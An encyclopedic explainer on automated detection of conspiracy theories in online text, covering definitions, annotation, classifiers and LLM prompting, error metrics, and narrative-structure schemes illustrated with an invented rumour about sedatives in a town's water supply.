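# Automated detection of conspiracy theories in online text

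## What detecting conspiracy theories in text involves

Automated detection of conspiracy theories uses software, now mostly language models, to find posts, messages and articles that promote a conspiracy theory. Researchers use it to study how these theories spread, monitoring groups use it to follow what circulates on a platform, and platforms use it to choose which posts to review or show to fewer people. The work is automated because there is too much text for people to read. *COCO* (Langguth, Schroeder and colleagues, 2023), a labelled collection of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, started from about two billion tweets, retweets, quotes and replies, of which annotators read 3,495.

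The hard part is telling whether a writer is promoting a conspiracy theory, because people who report on these theories, argue against them or laugh at them use much the same vocabulary.

### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains events by a group's secret, harmful plan. *ConspirED* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset of conspiracy articles, notes that scholars have no universally accepted definition. The definition here requires harm because otherwise even the explanation of a surprise party would qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* uses this example to show why the barest definition, a theory that involves a conspiracy, may need an extra condition such as nefariousness.

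A conspiracy is a plot, and some plots are real. In Watergate, Republican officials acting for the White House bugged the Democratic National Committee. Scholars disagree about whether an account of such a plot is still a conspiracy theory once someone has proved it. In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) say it is. Their definition covers any effort to explain an event by the machinations of powerful people who try to conceal their role, and they list Watergate and MKULTRA, the CIA's secret drug experiments, among the theories that turned out to be true. In *Political paranoia and conspiracy theories*, the psychologists Swami and Furnham use a working definition that requires "a set of false beliefs" involving a group that believers take to be omnipresent and omnipotent. They distinguish such beliefs from what they call conspiratorial politics, the covert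 dealings of real groups.

Sunstein and Vermeule accept that some conspiracy theories are true, but they confine the rest of their article to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified, because they ask how officials might undermine such theories. The philosopher Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, accuses them of equivocating over the term, and attributes this to a widespread assumption that conspiracy theories tend to be false, unjustified and harmful. A detection project can make the same mistake if annotators label texts under a neutral definition and the researchers then present the totals as amounts of falsehood.

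A definition that requires conspiracy theories to be false is hard for software to apply. A classifier receives only the text, so somebody would have to establish the facts separately, often facts about motives that no outsider can check. Carvalho, Caled and Silva (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Conspiracy Theories and Opinion*, point out that conspiracy theories mix facts about known events with speculation about the motives behind them, and that systems built to sort true from misleading information often fail on them for that reason. Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024), in *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, leave truth out of their definition and require only that the text accuse an agent of an action that serves a secretive and malevolent objective. Langguth and colleagues set a weaker condition than falsity, which is that the accusations be "disproved or unproven". Leaving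 truth out is probably the most workable choice for a classifier, but it means that an early and correct accusation against real plotters would also count as a conspiracy theory.

Conspiracy theories overlap only partly with misinformation and disinformation. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, call false news misinformation when the people spreading it mean no harm, and disinformation when they share it to cause harm. A claim is a conspiracy theory if it alleges a plot, regardless of whether it is false or what the sharer intends. The belief that smoking does not cause cancer is false and dangerous, as Sunstein and Vermeule observe, but it alleges no plot. It becomes a conspiracy theory when someone adds that doctors know this and are hiding it. When sorting tweets, Langguth and colleagues kept worries about vaccine safety out of their conspiracy categories. They also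 excluded the bare claim that the coronavirus came from a laboratory, since an accidental release would have no culprit.

### Topic, story and endorsement

Even with a definition in hand, "is this text conspiratorial?" can mean three things. Is its topic a conspiracy theory? Does it tell one? Does its author endorse it, that is, support the theory? An invented rumour about a town's water supply shows how the answers come apart. One resident posts:

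> The water company is putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet, and the council is covering it up.

A local reporter posts:

> Leaflets in the town centre claim that the water company is putting sedatives in the supply to keep people quiet and that the council is covering it up.

And a neighbour posts:

> Right, the water company is putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet, and the council is covering it up. This council can't organise a bin collection.

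All three posts share a topic and tell the whole story, with a perpetrator, a plan, secrecy and victims, but only the first author endorses it. The neighbour's opening sentence nearly repeats the resident's, and a reader needs the remark about the bins to recognise the joke. A post asking when the council will discuss the water rumours would share the topic without telling the story.

Published work on "conspiracy detection" covers all of these questions, often under the same name. *ConspEmoLLM* (2024), which presents a language model adapted to the task, treats two of them separately. One task is to tell whether a tweet mentions any of 12 known theories, and the other is to tell whether its intention is unrelated to conspiracy theories, related to them or conspiratorial. One of the classifier instructions in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*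 (2026) covers only relevance. It tells a model to output 1 if a text is "conspiracy relevant", and all three posts would get a 1 if the water rumour were about COVID-19. Macko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, built a system to tell whether a Reddit comment expresses a conspiracy belief, and of the three posts only the resident's does. A system's score on one of these tasks is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

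Macko's system was an entry in PsyCoMark, a 2026 competition in which teams also had to mark narrative elements such as the actor, the action and the victim. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues, 2026), which describes another entry, reproduces a one-sentence text from the competition's data about Germany upsetting other EU states by securing a disproportionately large share of vaccines. The annotators found an actor, an action, a victim, an effect and evidence in it, but the text is classed as non-conspiratorial.

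### Forums and keyword lists

Early studies used stand-ins for endorsement, such as where a text appeared, instead of reading each text to judge whether it endorsed a theory. Diab and colleagues list a series of studies, from 2015 onwards, that treated everything as conspiratorial if it appeared in a conspiracy-themed Reddit forum, Facebook page or section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit. This method takes little effort and yields a lot of text. But people also visit such forums to debunk theories, ask questions and argue, and when Diab and colleagues classified the posts in 12 of them, only about a third promoted a theory. The method also misses conspiratorial writing that appears elsewhere.

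The other stand-in was vocabulary. In a study of the QAnon movement on Facebook, described by Diab and colleagues, researchers searched for 14 core terms such as "qanon" and "greatawakening" and 40 looser ones. Another group, according to *YouNICon* (2023), a paper on a dataset of conspiracy videos, studied tweets containing the word "conspiracy", which sceptics surely use at least as readily as believers do. Keyword lists miss some expressions of a theory and pick up text that doesn't endorse it. As Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, the same theory can travel under many slogans, hashtags and insinuations, and the same words can be used to endorse, reject, mock or simply discuss it.

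*COCO* gives a rough measure of one of these failures. Langguth and colleagues chose tweets using a list of conspiracy-related keywords, then filtered them by length, links and location. Of the 3,495 tweets that annotators read, 1,797 promoted a conspiracy theory or other misinformation, 790 mentioned one without supporting it, and 908 were unrelated to any of the categories. So about half of these keyword matches promoted neither a conspiracy theory nor other misinformation. Nobody labelled the tweets without a keyword, so it is unknown how many relevant tweets the list missed.

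Pustet, Steffen and Mihaljević (2024), in *Detection of Conspiracy Theories Beyond Keyword Bias in German-Language Telegram*, cite evidence that terms such as "big pharma" and "NWO" (New World Order, a supposed secret world government) identify conspiratorial web pages quite well. But they point out that researchers assembled most English training collections with keyword filters. A classifier trained on such a collection may learn the keywords, and testing it on texts from the same collection will not expose the problem. Pustet and colleagues instead used messages drawn at random from around 100 German Telegram channels, and they removed from the conspiratorial examples any message that contained only a reference such as a hashtag. The channels were known for spreading conspiracy theories, so the study still relied on where texts were posted, but only to find texts worth labelling.

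### Building a detector

Detection begins with collecting texts. Diab and colleagues downloaded about 1.1 million Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022 and drew a random sample of 750 for people to label. The annotators need a codebook, a written set of rules for deciding which texts count. In this study's codebook, a post counts if its main narrative represents a known conspiracy theory or suggests a secret plan, and if its author shows some agreement with it. Most of the other rules cover difficult cases. A rhetorical question can express support, but a genuine request for information does not. A post does not count if it only expresses anger at the authorities or if its author's support is highly ambiguous.

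Other teams used different rules. The annotators of *COCO* counted suggestive questions as conspiratorial, along with posts that presented an impossible claim as merely possible. Tschofenig and colleagues counted only tweets that explicitly affirmed a theory. Annotators could therefore label a hinting, half-serious post conspiratorial in one dataset but not in the other.

Annotators then label the texts. The five coders on the Reddit project practised for at least four hours and worked independently at first, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Langguth and colleagues gave each tweet to three annotators and used the majority label. Annotators also need a way to handle borderline texts, whose conspiratorial content or endorsement is so ambiguous that careful readers disagree. PsyCoMark includes a "Can't tell" label, which applies to 18.1 per cent of its roughly 4,100 Reddit texts,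 while 35.3 per cent are labelled "Yes" and 46.6 per cent "No". The official scoring leaves out the "Can't tell" texts, so a team's result measures its system's performance only on texts labelled "Yes" or "No".

Once people have labelled a set of example texts, a team can use them to train a fine-tuned encoder, a smaller language model that learns from the examples to output a class. Teams usually start with BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which have already processed a large amount of ordinary text. The encoder splits a post into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Marhoefer and colleagues used the large version of RoBERTa, took the 1,024 numbers at a marker that stands for the whole text, and fed them into a small added network with one output for each label. During training, the software compares these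 outputs with the human label and adjusts both the encoder and the added network to reduce the error. Their training made up to eight passes through the examples, stopping early if results on a held-back tenth of them no longer improved. The encoder learns about conspiracy theories from the examples without being given a definition, so it also picks up any quirks they have.

The alternative is to prompt a large language model (LLM) by describing the task in words. A zero-shot prompt includes no examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a handful. Diab and colleagues tried both in September 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models. In their simplest prompt, they asked whether a text "describes a conspiracy theory or not". Taken literally, that is also true of the reporter's post about the leaflets. In a longer prompt based on the codebook, they told the model to extract the claim,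 decide whether it is a known theory or suggests a hidden plan, decide whether the text supports it, and then answer. Researchers can rewrite such a prompt in minutes, but they still need labelled texts to check whether the new wording works. Some researchers combine the two approaches. Macko fine-tuned a large model, and Tschofenig and colleagues trained a separate version of BLOOMZ-1.7B, a mid-sized model, for each conspiracy narrative they tracked.

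Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1 and flag texts that score above a chosen threshold. Tschofenig and colleagues set theirs at 0.80 because they preferred missing some endorsements to counting false ones. Pustet and colleagues prompted three models from 2023 for a probability and found that the best threshold was 0.7 for GPT-4, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Llama 2. At these thresholds, a text with a score of 0.75 would get a flag from GPT-4 but not from the other two, so it is unwise to treat the scores as literal probabilities.

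### Measuring the errors

Suppose a detector goes through 100 texts, of which human annotators consider 20 conspiratorial. The numbers are invented.

| | Conspiratorial | Not conspiratorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The eight harmless texts that the detector flagged are false positives, and the four conspiratorial texts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are conspiratorial, here 16 out of 24, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of conspiratorial texts that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

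F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 in the table. It stays close to the lower of the two figures. A detector that flagged all 100 texts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20; the ordinary average of those is 0.60, but the F1 is only 0.33. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. Harmless texts are usually easier to classify correctly (their F1 in the table is 0.92), so the macro F1, 0.83, is higher than the F1 for conspiracy theories alone. Pustet and colleagues report an F1 of 0.79 for the conspiratorial class and a macro F1 of 0.85 for their best encoder.

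Prevalence is the share of all texts in a collection that are conspiratorial, 20 per cent in the table. It depends heavily on how the texts were collected. It is 51 per cent in *COCO*, where texts were selected by keyword, and 20.63 per cent among the 2,077 Telegram messages of *Conspiracy Frame* (2026). In an unfiltered stream of tweets it is so low that Langguth and colleagues gave up on random sampling. Low prevalence makes simple accuracy misleading. The detector in the table classifies 88 of the 100 texts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 80 correctly.

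Measuring agreement between annotators runs into the same problem, and kappa is the usual way around it. The table can also be read as the verdicts of two people, with one person's choices in the rows and the other's in the columns. They agree on 88 of the 100 texts, but two people who labelled 24 and 20 texts "conspiratorial" at random would agree on about 66. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance (88 minus 65.6) by the most that was possible (100 minus 65.6), which gives 0.65. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The 92 per cent average agreement that Langguth and colleagues report is a raw percentage, over categories to which most tweets do not belong, so it cannot be compared directly with the average kappa of 0.41 in *Conspiracy Frame*.

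### What happens to a flag

In research, flags serve as data. Tschofenig and colleagues ran their classifiers over 7.6 million tweets from 7,416 users and used the flags to date each user's first public endorsement of each theory, to study the order in which people adopted them. Being flagged had no consequences for the users, and the researchers could accept a strict threshold that missed some endorsements.

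Disinformation monitoring means tracking which misleading narratives circulate, where and how much, usually without removing anything. Analysts mostly use a detector's flags for totals and comparisons. Pustet and colleagues, who plan to work with non-governmental organisations on this use, applied their encoder to about 2.4 million messages from 215 German-language Telegram channels that mobilised against pandemic measures. It flagged 11.74 per cent of the messages overall, and as many as 40 per cent in one channel. An analyst can rank channels by their share of flagged messages to decide which to read. Occasional errors will seldom change the order much, but a recurring one could, such as misjudging the jokes in a channel full of them.

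Moderation is the use in which a flag can affect the person who wrote the text. A platform may send the post to a human reviewer, label it, show it to fewer people or take it down. *Among Us* (2025), a study of how conspiracy theorists write on Reddit, suggests that language models, which earlier work used to identify conspiratorial content on TikTok, could help moderators. Diab and colleagues recommend that platforms build better detection into moderation to make conspiratorial content less visible. If a platform did this with a detector that took the neighbour's joke about the bin collection seriously, it would show the neighbour's post to fewer people, as well as the resident's.

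## The case for detecting narrative structure

Conspiracy theories change subject faster than researchers can label examples. A classifier trained on tweets about vaccines and 5G masts has no examples of whatever theory follows the next epidemic or election. Supporters of structural detection argue that the underlying story stays much the same, in that one group secretly harms another. If they are right, a detector that looks for the parts of that story should recognise theories on subjects it wasn't trained on. It can also mark the words that express each part, so a moderator who doubts a flag can see which accusation prompted it.

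In *The Government Spies Using Our Webcams*, Samory and Mitra (2018) illustrate a recurring story with three statements: the CIA provokes "FAKE NEWS" about Russian election hacking, the DEA (the US drug enforcement agency) orchestrates a disinformation campaign to conceal its surveillance powers, and the FBI fabricates a hoax about ISIS coins. The statements have no word in common, yet each accuses a government agency of controlling information to manipulate the public. Folklorists, who face the same kind of variety in the thousand or more versions of Cinderella, catalogue folktales by recurring motifs.

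Narrative structure is useful to a detector only if the same story recurs across conspiracy theories and is mostly absent from other texts. Researchers have put more effort into showing that it recurs. Whether it is absent from ordinary criticism and news depends a good deal on which parts of the story an annotation scheme marks.

### Agents, actions and targets

Samory and Mitra studied the whole history of r/conspiracy, a Reddit forum, from January 2008 to June 2017, about 400,000 submissions and 6 million comments. They reduced the titles of submissions to triplets of an agent, an action and a target. A parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, found the subject, verb and object, so the statement about the coins became (FBI, fabricates, hoax). They discarded triplets as too vague if the only agent or target was a pronoun, so "they are poisoning us" would be excluded.

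They then grouped the triplets by meaning. A model trained on the forum's comments turned each word or phrase into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar contexts. Two triplets counted as similar if their agents were close in meaning and related to their actions and targets in similar ways. Clustering produced 12 groups, which Samory and Mitra call narrative-motifs. Three people examined typical members of each group and named what they had in common. The example statements belong to "governmental agency–controls–communications". Other motifs include "political leader–usurps–power" and "religious group–attacks–population".

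The motifs carry information that topics do not. The statement about the ISIS coins and another, in which Russia accuses the United States of defending ISIS, share a topic but fall under different motifs, one about disinformation and the other about covert warfare. This is decent evidence that a small stock of stories recurs across subjects, at least within one forum over nine years.

It is weaker evidence for a detector because Samory and Mitra did not compare the forum with ordinary news, and some of their motifs would probably fit news quite well. One is "science–uncovers–health threat". Another is the motif for oppressive law officers, where a typical title, about Chicago police detaining Americans at secret interrogation sites, could be a newspaper headline. Part of the problem is that triplets do not record secrecy. Most of the scholarly definitions that Samory and Mitra collected mention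 a secret, covert or hidden plan, but "the council sold the playground" and "the council secretly sold the playground" yield the same subject, verb and object.

### Pizzagate and Bridgegate as networks

People seldom tell a whole conspiracy theory in one post. They add a suspicion or a name, and other users fill in the rest. In *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative*, Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020) therefore reconstructed the story from a large collection of texts. They did this for one invented plot and one real one to see whether the two differ in structure.

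The invented plot was Pizzagate. In 2016, users of Reddit and other sites read coded messages into the hacked emails of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They concluded that Clinton was involved in a child sex trafficking ring in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. The real plot was Bridgegate. In 2013, aides to New Jersey governor Chris Christie and their allies in the Port Authority closed toll lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish the mayor of Fort Lee for refusing to endorse Christie. They passed the closures off as a traffic study. The researchers used 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about Bridgegate.

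Their software first broke sentences into pairs of things joined by a relationship. From a sentence about emails stolen from Podesta, it extracted (emails, stolen from, John Podesta) and (John Podesta, is, chair of Clinton campaign). Where it could, it replaced pronouns with the names they stood for. It then grouped phrases for the same person, place or thing, such as "Clinton" and "Hillary", into a node. It used the language model BERT to split large nodes into narrower ones, such as "Clinton Foundation", and represented relationships as lines between nodes.

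Each line needed a label, and common verbs such as "is" make poor ones. The researchers compared a verb's share of all verbs in sentences that mention both nodes with its share in the whole collection, and ranked verbs by the logarithm of the ratio:

score(verb) = ln(share in sentences with both nodes ÷ share in the whole collection)

Suppose "threaten" accounts for 5 per cent of the verbs in sentences about two people but only 0.5 per cent of those in the whole collection. Its score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A verb with the same share in both sets has a score of 0, however often it occurs.

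Finally, the software looked for communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to one another and fewer to the rest of the network. The result depends partly on a random starting point, so the researchers repeated the search and grouped nodes that shared a community in at least 70 per cent of runs. The core of the Pizzagate network covered four areas: Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, casual dining, and child trafficking and Satanism. These have little to do with one another outside the theory. When the researchers deleted the links that ran through WikiLeaks, which had published the emails, the areas were no longer connected.

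Deleting Bridget Kelly, one of the main conspirators, did not break up the Bridgegate network, because everyone in it was part of New Jersey politics and would have been connected even without a plot. The Pizzagate cast was complete after about a month, while the Bridgegate cast took nearly six years to complete, as court cases and new revelations added names.

Tangherlini and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory may typically have a small cast and join several unrelated areas by a few fragile links, but they warn that two cases cannot establish this. Another reason for caution is that forum users wrote the texts about the invented plot, while journalists wrote those about the real one. Reporters who follow a court case for years will keep adding names, whatever sort of plot they are covering. A fairer comparison would also need forum posts about a real plot or news reports about an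 invented one.

The method is also of little help in judging a single post, since it needs a whole collection, and it cannot show whether a writer endorses the story. The researchers checked their Pizzagate network against a *New York Times* illustration explaining the theory and found nearly all the same people and places, even though the newspaper was reporting the theory and the forum users were promoting it.

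A network is more useful than a count of conspiratorial posts for finding out whom a theory puts at risk. In December 2016 Edgar Welch went to the Comet Ping Pong pizzeria to "investigate" Pizzagate and fired a rifle inside. The pizzeria and its owner, James Alefantis, are among the most prominent nodes in the Pizzagate network, but a count of posts would not have pointed to the restaurant.

### Which parts of the story to mark

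Other schemes break a single text into elements, and Diab and colleagues describe two. Zonis and Joseph (1994) named four components: several actors joining together, a secret agreement, a hidden goal, and a perception that the goal is unlawful or malevolent. Introne and colleagues (2020) used six: events, actors, goal, actions, consequences and target. *Mapping the Narrative Ecosystem of Conspiracy Theories in Online Anti-vaccination Discussions* (Korsunska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which Introne co-wrote, recommends narrative as a tool partly because it is "domain agnostic", meaning that the same analysis works on any subject.

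Competitions have turned such lists into tasks for software. PAN's *Oppositional thinking analysis*, a 2024 competition, used English and Spanish Telegram messages about COVID-19, some of them conspiratorial and some merely critical of the authorities. Annotators marked six types of span:

- agents, who are behind the plot
- facilitators, such as the media, who collaborate with the agents
- victims
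- campaigners, who expose the plot
- objectives
- negative effects

The organisers added facilitators and campaigners because they were interested in conflict between groups. They argue that a facilitator is a "tangible" opponent, unlike a secret elite, which is hard to confront. In one of their examples, the writer claims that vaccines are killing and injuring the next generation "just as the Clintons and other Moloch worshippers want". The annotators marked the killing and injuring as a negative effect, "the next generation" as the victim, and the Clintons and the other worshippers as agents.

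The *Task Overview* for PsyCoMark, a 2026 competition that Samory helped to organise, defines five markers. An actor is an individual or group, an action is what the actor does, an effect is a consequence of the action, a victim is anyone harmed, and evidence is any claim or proof that supports the theory. Marking evidence is unusual but seems worthwhile, because people who post about conspiracy theories spend a lot of time arguing for them. According to the competition's *Dataset Description*, annotators marked evidence 989 times in a trial release of about 1,000 texts, almost as often as they marked effects.

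The table compares the lists with the elements of the Conspiracy Frame, a scheme from March 2026. It leaves out the narrative graphs, which have no fixed set of elements.

| | Samory and Mitra | Introne and colleagues | Zonis and Joseph | PAN | PsyCoMark | *Conspiracy Frame* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | agent | actors | actors joining together | agent, facilitator | actor | out-group |
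| Plan or action | action | actions, goal | malevolent goal | objective | action | plan |
| Secrecy | none | none | secret agreement, hidden goal | none | none | secret |
| Target | target | target | none | victim | victim | in-group |
| Consequence | sometimes the target | consequences | none | negative effect | effect | none |
| Evidence | none | none | none | none | evidence | separate question |
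| Call to action | none | none | none | none | none | call to action |

Two elements have no row of their own: PAN's campaigners and Introne's events, which are the happenings that a theory sets out to explain.

Four of the six schemes omit secrecy: Samory and Mitra's triplets, Introne's elements, PAN's span types and PsyCoMark's markers. This is odd, since many definitions of a conspiracy theory include it. One likely reason is that writers seldom state it outright. The Conspiracy Frame paper compares the words in its marked plan and secrecy spans with FrameNet, a database that sorts words by the kind of situation they evoke. The categories for carrying out a plan and for keeping something hidden were not among the ten most frequent. The most frequent category was statements, which includes words such as "tell", "report" and "declare", because writers tend to suggest concealment by describing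 what officials and the media say.

Without a marker for secrecy, the scheme can miss what separates a conspiratorial text from a non-conspiratorial one, as two PsyCoMark texts reproduced by Marhoefer and colleagues show. Annotators found all five markers in both. One is the non-conspiratorial sentence about Germany taking a large share of the EU's vaccines. The other, about the death of a man named Jeffrey, is conspiratorial and includes the words "So they want us to believe it was a suicide". The phrase "want us to believe" is an accusation of deceit, which none of the five markers covers.

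### The Conspiracy Frame's rule

The Conspiracy Frame bases its definition of a conspiracy theory on semiotics, the study of signs and meaning. In a conspiracy theory, an evil group's secret plan causes some circumstance, hurts a group of victims, and will lead to catastrophe unless somebody stops it. The Conspiracy Frame also provides a rule for deciding whether a text counts as a conspiracy theory.

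The researchers divide their five elements into core and non-core ones. The core elements are the plan, such as "forced vaccination", and the secret, meaning anything that makes the plan sound hidden, such as "the Big Media is misleading". The non-core elements are the out-group ("them"), the in-group ("us") and the call to action, which is what people should do to prevent the catastrophe. The annotation guidelines combine them as follows:

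1. A text is conspiratorial if something in it indicates a plan or event that is the fault of an out-group and harms an in-group. The writer may leave either group implied.
2. The reader must be able to identify the plan.
3. A text with only non-core elements is not conspiratorial. The guidelines single out the call to action here: a summons to protest does not count by itself.
4. In a conspiratorial text, the annotator must mark a plan, a secret or both. Marking the other elements is optional.

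If a text fails the test, the next question is whether it contains a statement that someone could use as "proof" of a conspiratorial plan. "Three people in my street slept through their alarms today" is not a conspiracy theory, but a believer in the rumour about sedatives in the water could cite it. Keeping such statements separate from conspiracy theories is sensible because almost any odd fact can serve as evidence for some theory.

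The rule is looser than the definition, which requires a secret plan. Secrecy is a core element, but a text can qualify without it. The researchers' instructions to the language model Llama 3.3 follow the same rule. Their first example of a conspiratorial text, which many readers would call news, is an announcement that the US Justice Department was seizing 32 internet domains used in a Russian influence operation. The example has a plan, an out-group and an in-group marked, but no secret.

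### Taking a post apart

The rule is easier to follow on a single post. Here is the water rumour again, with a call to action added:

> The water company is putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet, and the council is covering it up. Stop paying your water bill.

The plan is "putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet", and the secret is "covering it up". The water company and the council are the out-group, "us" is the in-group, and the last sentence is the call to action. Each row of the next table shows the full post with something removed.

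| Removed | What remains | Conspiratorial? |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action | The water company is putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet, and the council is covering it up. | Yes |
| In-group | The water company is putting sedatives in the supply, and the council is covering it up. Stop paying your water bill. | Yes; anyone who drinks the water is an implied victim |
| Out-group | There are sedatives going into our supply to keep us quiet, and there's a cover-up. Stop paying your water bill. | Yes; the purpose and the cover-up imply a culprit |
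| Secret | The water company is putting sedatives in our supply to keep us quiet. Stop paying your water bill. | Yes |
| Plan | Don't trust the water company. The council is hiding something from us. Stop paying your water bill. | Doubtful |
| Plan and secret | The water company and the council don't care about us. Stop paying your water bill. | No |

The label becomes doubtful only when the text no longer includes a plan, since the guidelines require an identifiable plan but also let annotators mark a secret alone. A strict annotator would answer no because "something" is not a plan, but another might treat the hiding as the plan.

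Implied elements also depend on the rest of the text. Without the out-group, the post still implies a culprit, because sedatives that keep people quiet suggest that somebody wants them quiet. If the purpose and the cover-up are also removed, only "There are sedatives going into our supply" remains, which might describe an accident. A program that checks for each element separately would miss this. Diab and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they labelled posts by what a reader could understand from the context, whether or not the post named an agent, an action and an objective.

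Dropping the secrecy requirement makes little difference to the sedatives example, since drugging a town would require secrecy anyway. It matters more with everyday grievances. "The council is cutting our bus route so that its friends can build on the depot" has a plan, a culprit and victims, but it could be either a conspiracy theory or a fair summary of a public council meeting. Under the Conspiracy Frame's rule, an annotator can exclude it only by arguing that the council's purpose isn't evil enough.

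Some conspiratorial posts contain very little narrative structure for a detector to find. One example from Diab and colleagues warns readers to watch out for "chem trails" (supposed chemical spraying from aircraft) in the UK and adds that something is being hidden. The writer doesn't say who is spraying or why, because readers of such forums already know the story. Under the codebook, such a post can count as conspiratorial because it refers to a known theory, but recognizing the theory requires knowledge of the topic, which structural detection was meant to make unnecessary.

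The spans a detector marks may also fail to explain its label. PsyCoMark invites entrants to build "more explainable content moderation tools", but Marhoefer and colleagues trained one model to mark spans and another to label the text, and the second never received the output of the first. Seeing the spans beside the label would therefore not show a moderator how the system had reached it. The prompt for the Conspiracy Frame requests the label and the spans in one answer, but with the label first, so the label is fixed before the model picks out the evidence. A system that derived the label from the marked elements by a stated rule would be easier to check, though every mistake in the marking would carry over into that derivation.

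### Marking habits of reasoning

Instead of the parts of the story, a detector can look for the way the writer argues. In 2020 the cognitive scientists Lewandowsky and Cook published *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, a guide for teachers, fact-checkers and science communicators. It describes seven traits of conspiratorial thinking, with initials that spell CONSPIR. The team behind *ConspirED* used these traits to label texts. It merged "Something must be wrong", a default mistrust of official accounts, into "Overriding suspicion", because the difference rarely shows in writing. That left six traits, here with invented examples about the water rumour:

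| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | accepts ideas that cannot both be true | The sedatives don't even work. Why do you think everyone here is half asleep? |
| Overriding suspicion | distrusts any official account | If the water company says it's raining, I look out of the window. |
| Nefarious intent | assumes that the motives are evil | They want us docile. |
| Persecuted victim | sees oneself as both victim and hero | They'll come after me for this, but somebody has to say it. |
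| Immune to evidence | treats counter-evidence as part of the plot | The lab found nothing? Guess who pays the lab. |
| Re-interpreting randomness | sees design in chance events | The street lights failed the night the new pump started. That was no accident. |

The traits capture how a writer reasons, which the story elements miss. The reporter who wrote about the water leaflets told the whole story but did not argue in any of these ways. A believer who answers a clean laboratory result with "Guess who pays the lab" names no plan, so the reply might not count under the Conspiracy Frame, but it is a fairly clear sign that the writer believes the theory. Software would still have to work out whose reasoning it has found, because the reporter might quote the believer.

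To build the dataset, two annotators with master's-level training worked eight hours a week for 18 weeks. They marked the shortest stretch of text that expressed a trait, recorded every trait that applied, chose the dominant one and wrote a short justification. The training texts come from 41 conspiracy articles on events before 2020, such as the death of Princess Diana. The test texts come from 18 articles on a website known for spreading conspiracy theories, and cover later subjects, including COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. This split suits the structural argument because a model must find familiar habits of reasoning in stories about new events. Overriding suspicion and nefarious intent were the most common traits for both annotators, while contradictions and claims of persecution were rare.

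*ConspirED* deals with how people argue, not whether a theory is true, so nobody has to check claims about hidden motives. But the dataset is unsuited to deciding whether a text is conspiratorial, because every excerpt comes from a conspiracy article and shows at least one trait. A model trained on it learns to tell the traits apart but has no ordinary writing for comparison.

Ordinary writing may well contain the same traits. The paper notes similar reasoning in climate scepticism, vaccine hesitancy and mainstream political rhetoric. Its example of overriding suspicion is a sarcastic passage about carbon dioxide rising from 280 to 400 parts per million, which ends "The sky is falling!" It mocks a scientific consensus but mentions no plot. A detector that relied on this trait alone would flag many texts whose writers distrust an official account but don't accuse anyone of a conspiracy.

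## The case for learning the category from examples and definitions

A model trained on labelled posts, or given a good written definition, can classify a whole text at once without first identifying the perpetrator, the plan and the victims. These narrative elements still matter, because the people who label the posts or write the definition have them in mind.

Learning the category from examples and definitions suits conspiratorial posts, many of which leave out parts of the story. Annotators looked for an actor, a strategy and a goal in the German Telegram messages that Pustet and colleagues used, and found all three in only 26 per cent of the conspiratorial messages.

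Software is also much worse at finding the parts than at labelling the text. In the PsyCoMark competition, Marhoefer and colleagues' classifier, which did not use the spans, reached an F1 of 0.77. Their span model reached a macro F1 of 0.23, with 0.37 for actors and 0.14 for effects.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A span counted as correct only if the words it shared with the annotators' span made up at least half of all the words in either. The spans scored 0.65 under a looser rule on texts that the team had held back from training. The classifier's 0.77 is also somewhat inflated, because the official scoring left out the "Can't tell" texts. With those included, the classifier scored 0.67 on the held-back texts. Even so, the marked spans would be a poor basis for a detector's label.

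### Training on labelled posts

Fine-tuning adjusts an encoder to use whatever separates the labels, which need not be the topic. Suppose a training set contains many posts like the resident's rumour about sedatives, labelled conspiratorial, and many like the reporter's account of the leaflets, labelled not conspiratorial. The words "sedatives" and "water company" appear in both groups, so they don't separate the two, and training will give more weight to phrases that do, such as "leaflets claim that". But if the set contains only a few such news reports, the encoder can do almost as well on it by flagging everything about the water supply.

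The choice of model made a large difference when Diab and colleagues fine-tuned six pre-trained models on about 600 Reddit posts. They had 750 labelled posts, of which 248 promoted a conspiracy theory. They split these into five parts and tested the models on each part in turn after training on the other four. RoBERTa did best, with a precision of 70 per cent, a recall of 74 per cent and an F1 of 0.714. T5 did worst, flagging almost everything and scoring an F1 of 0.50.

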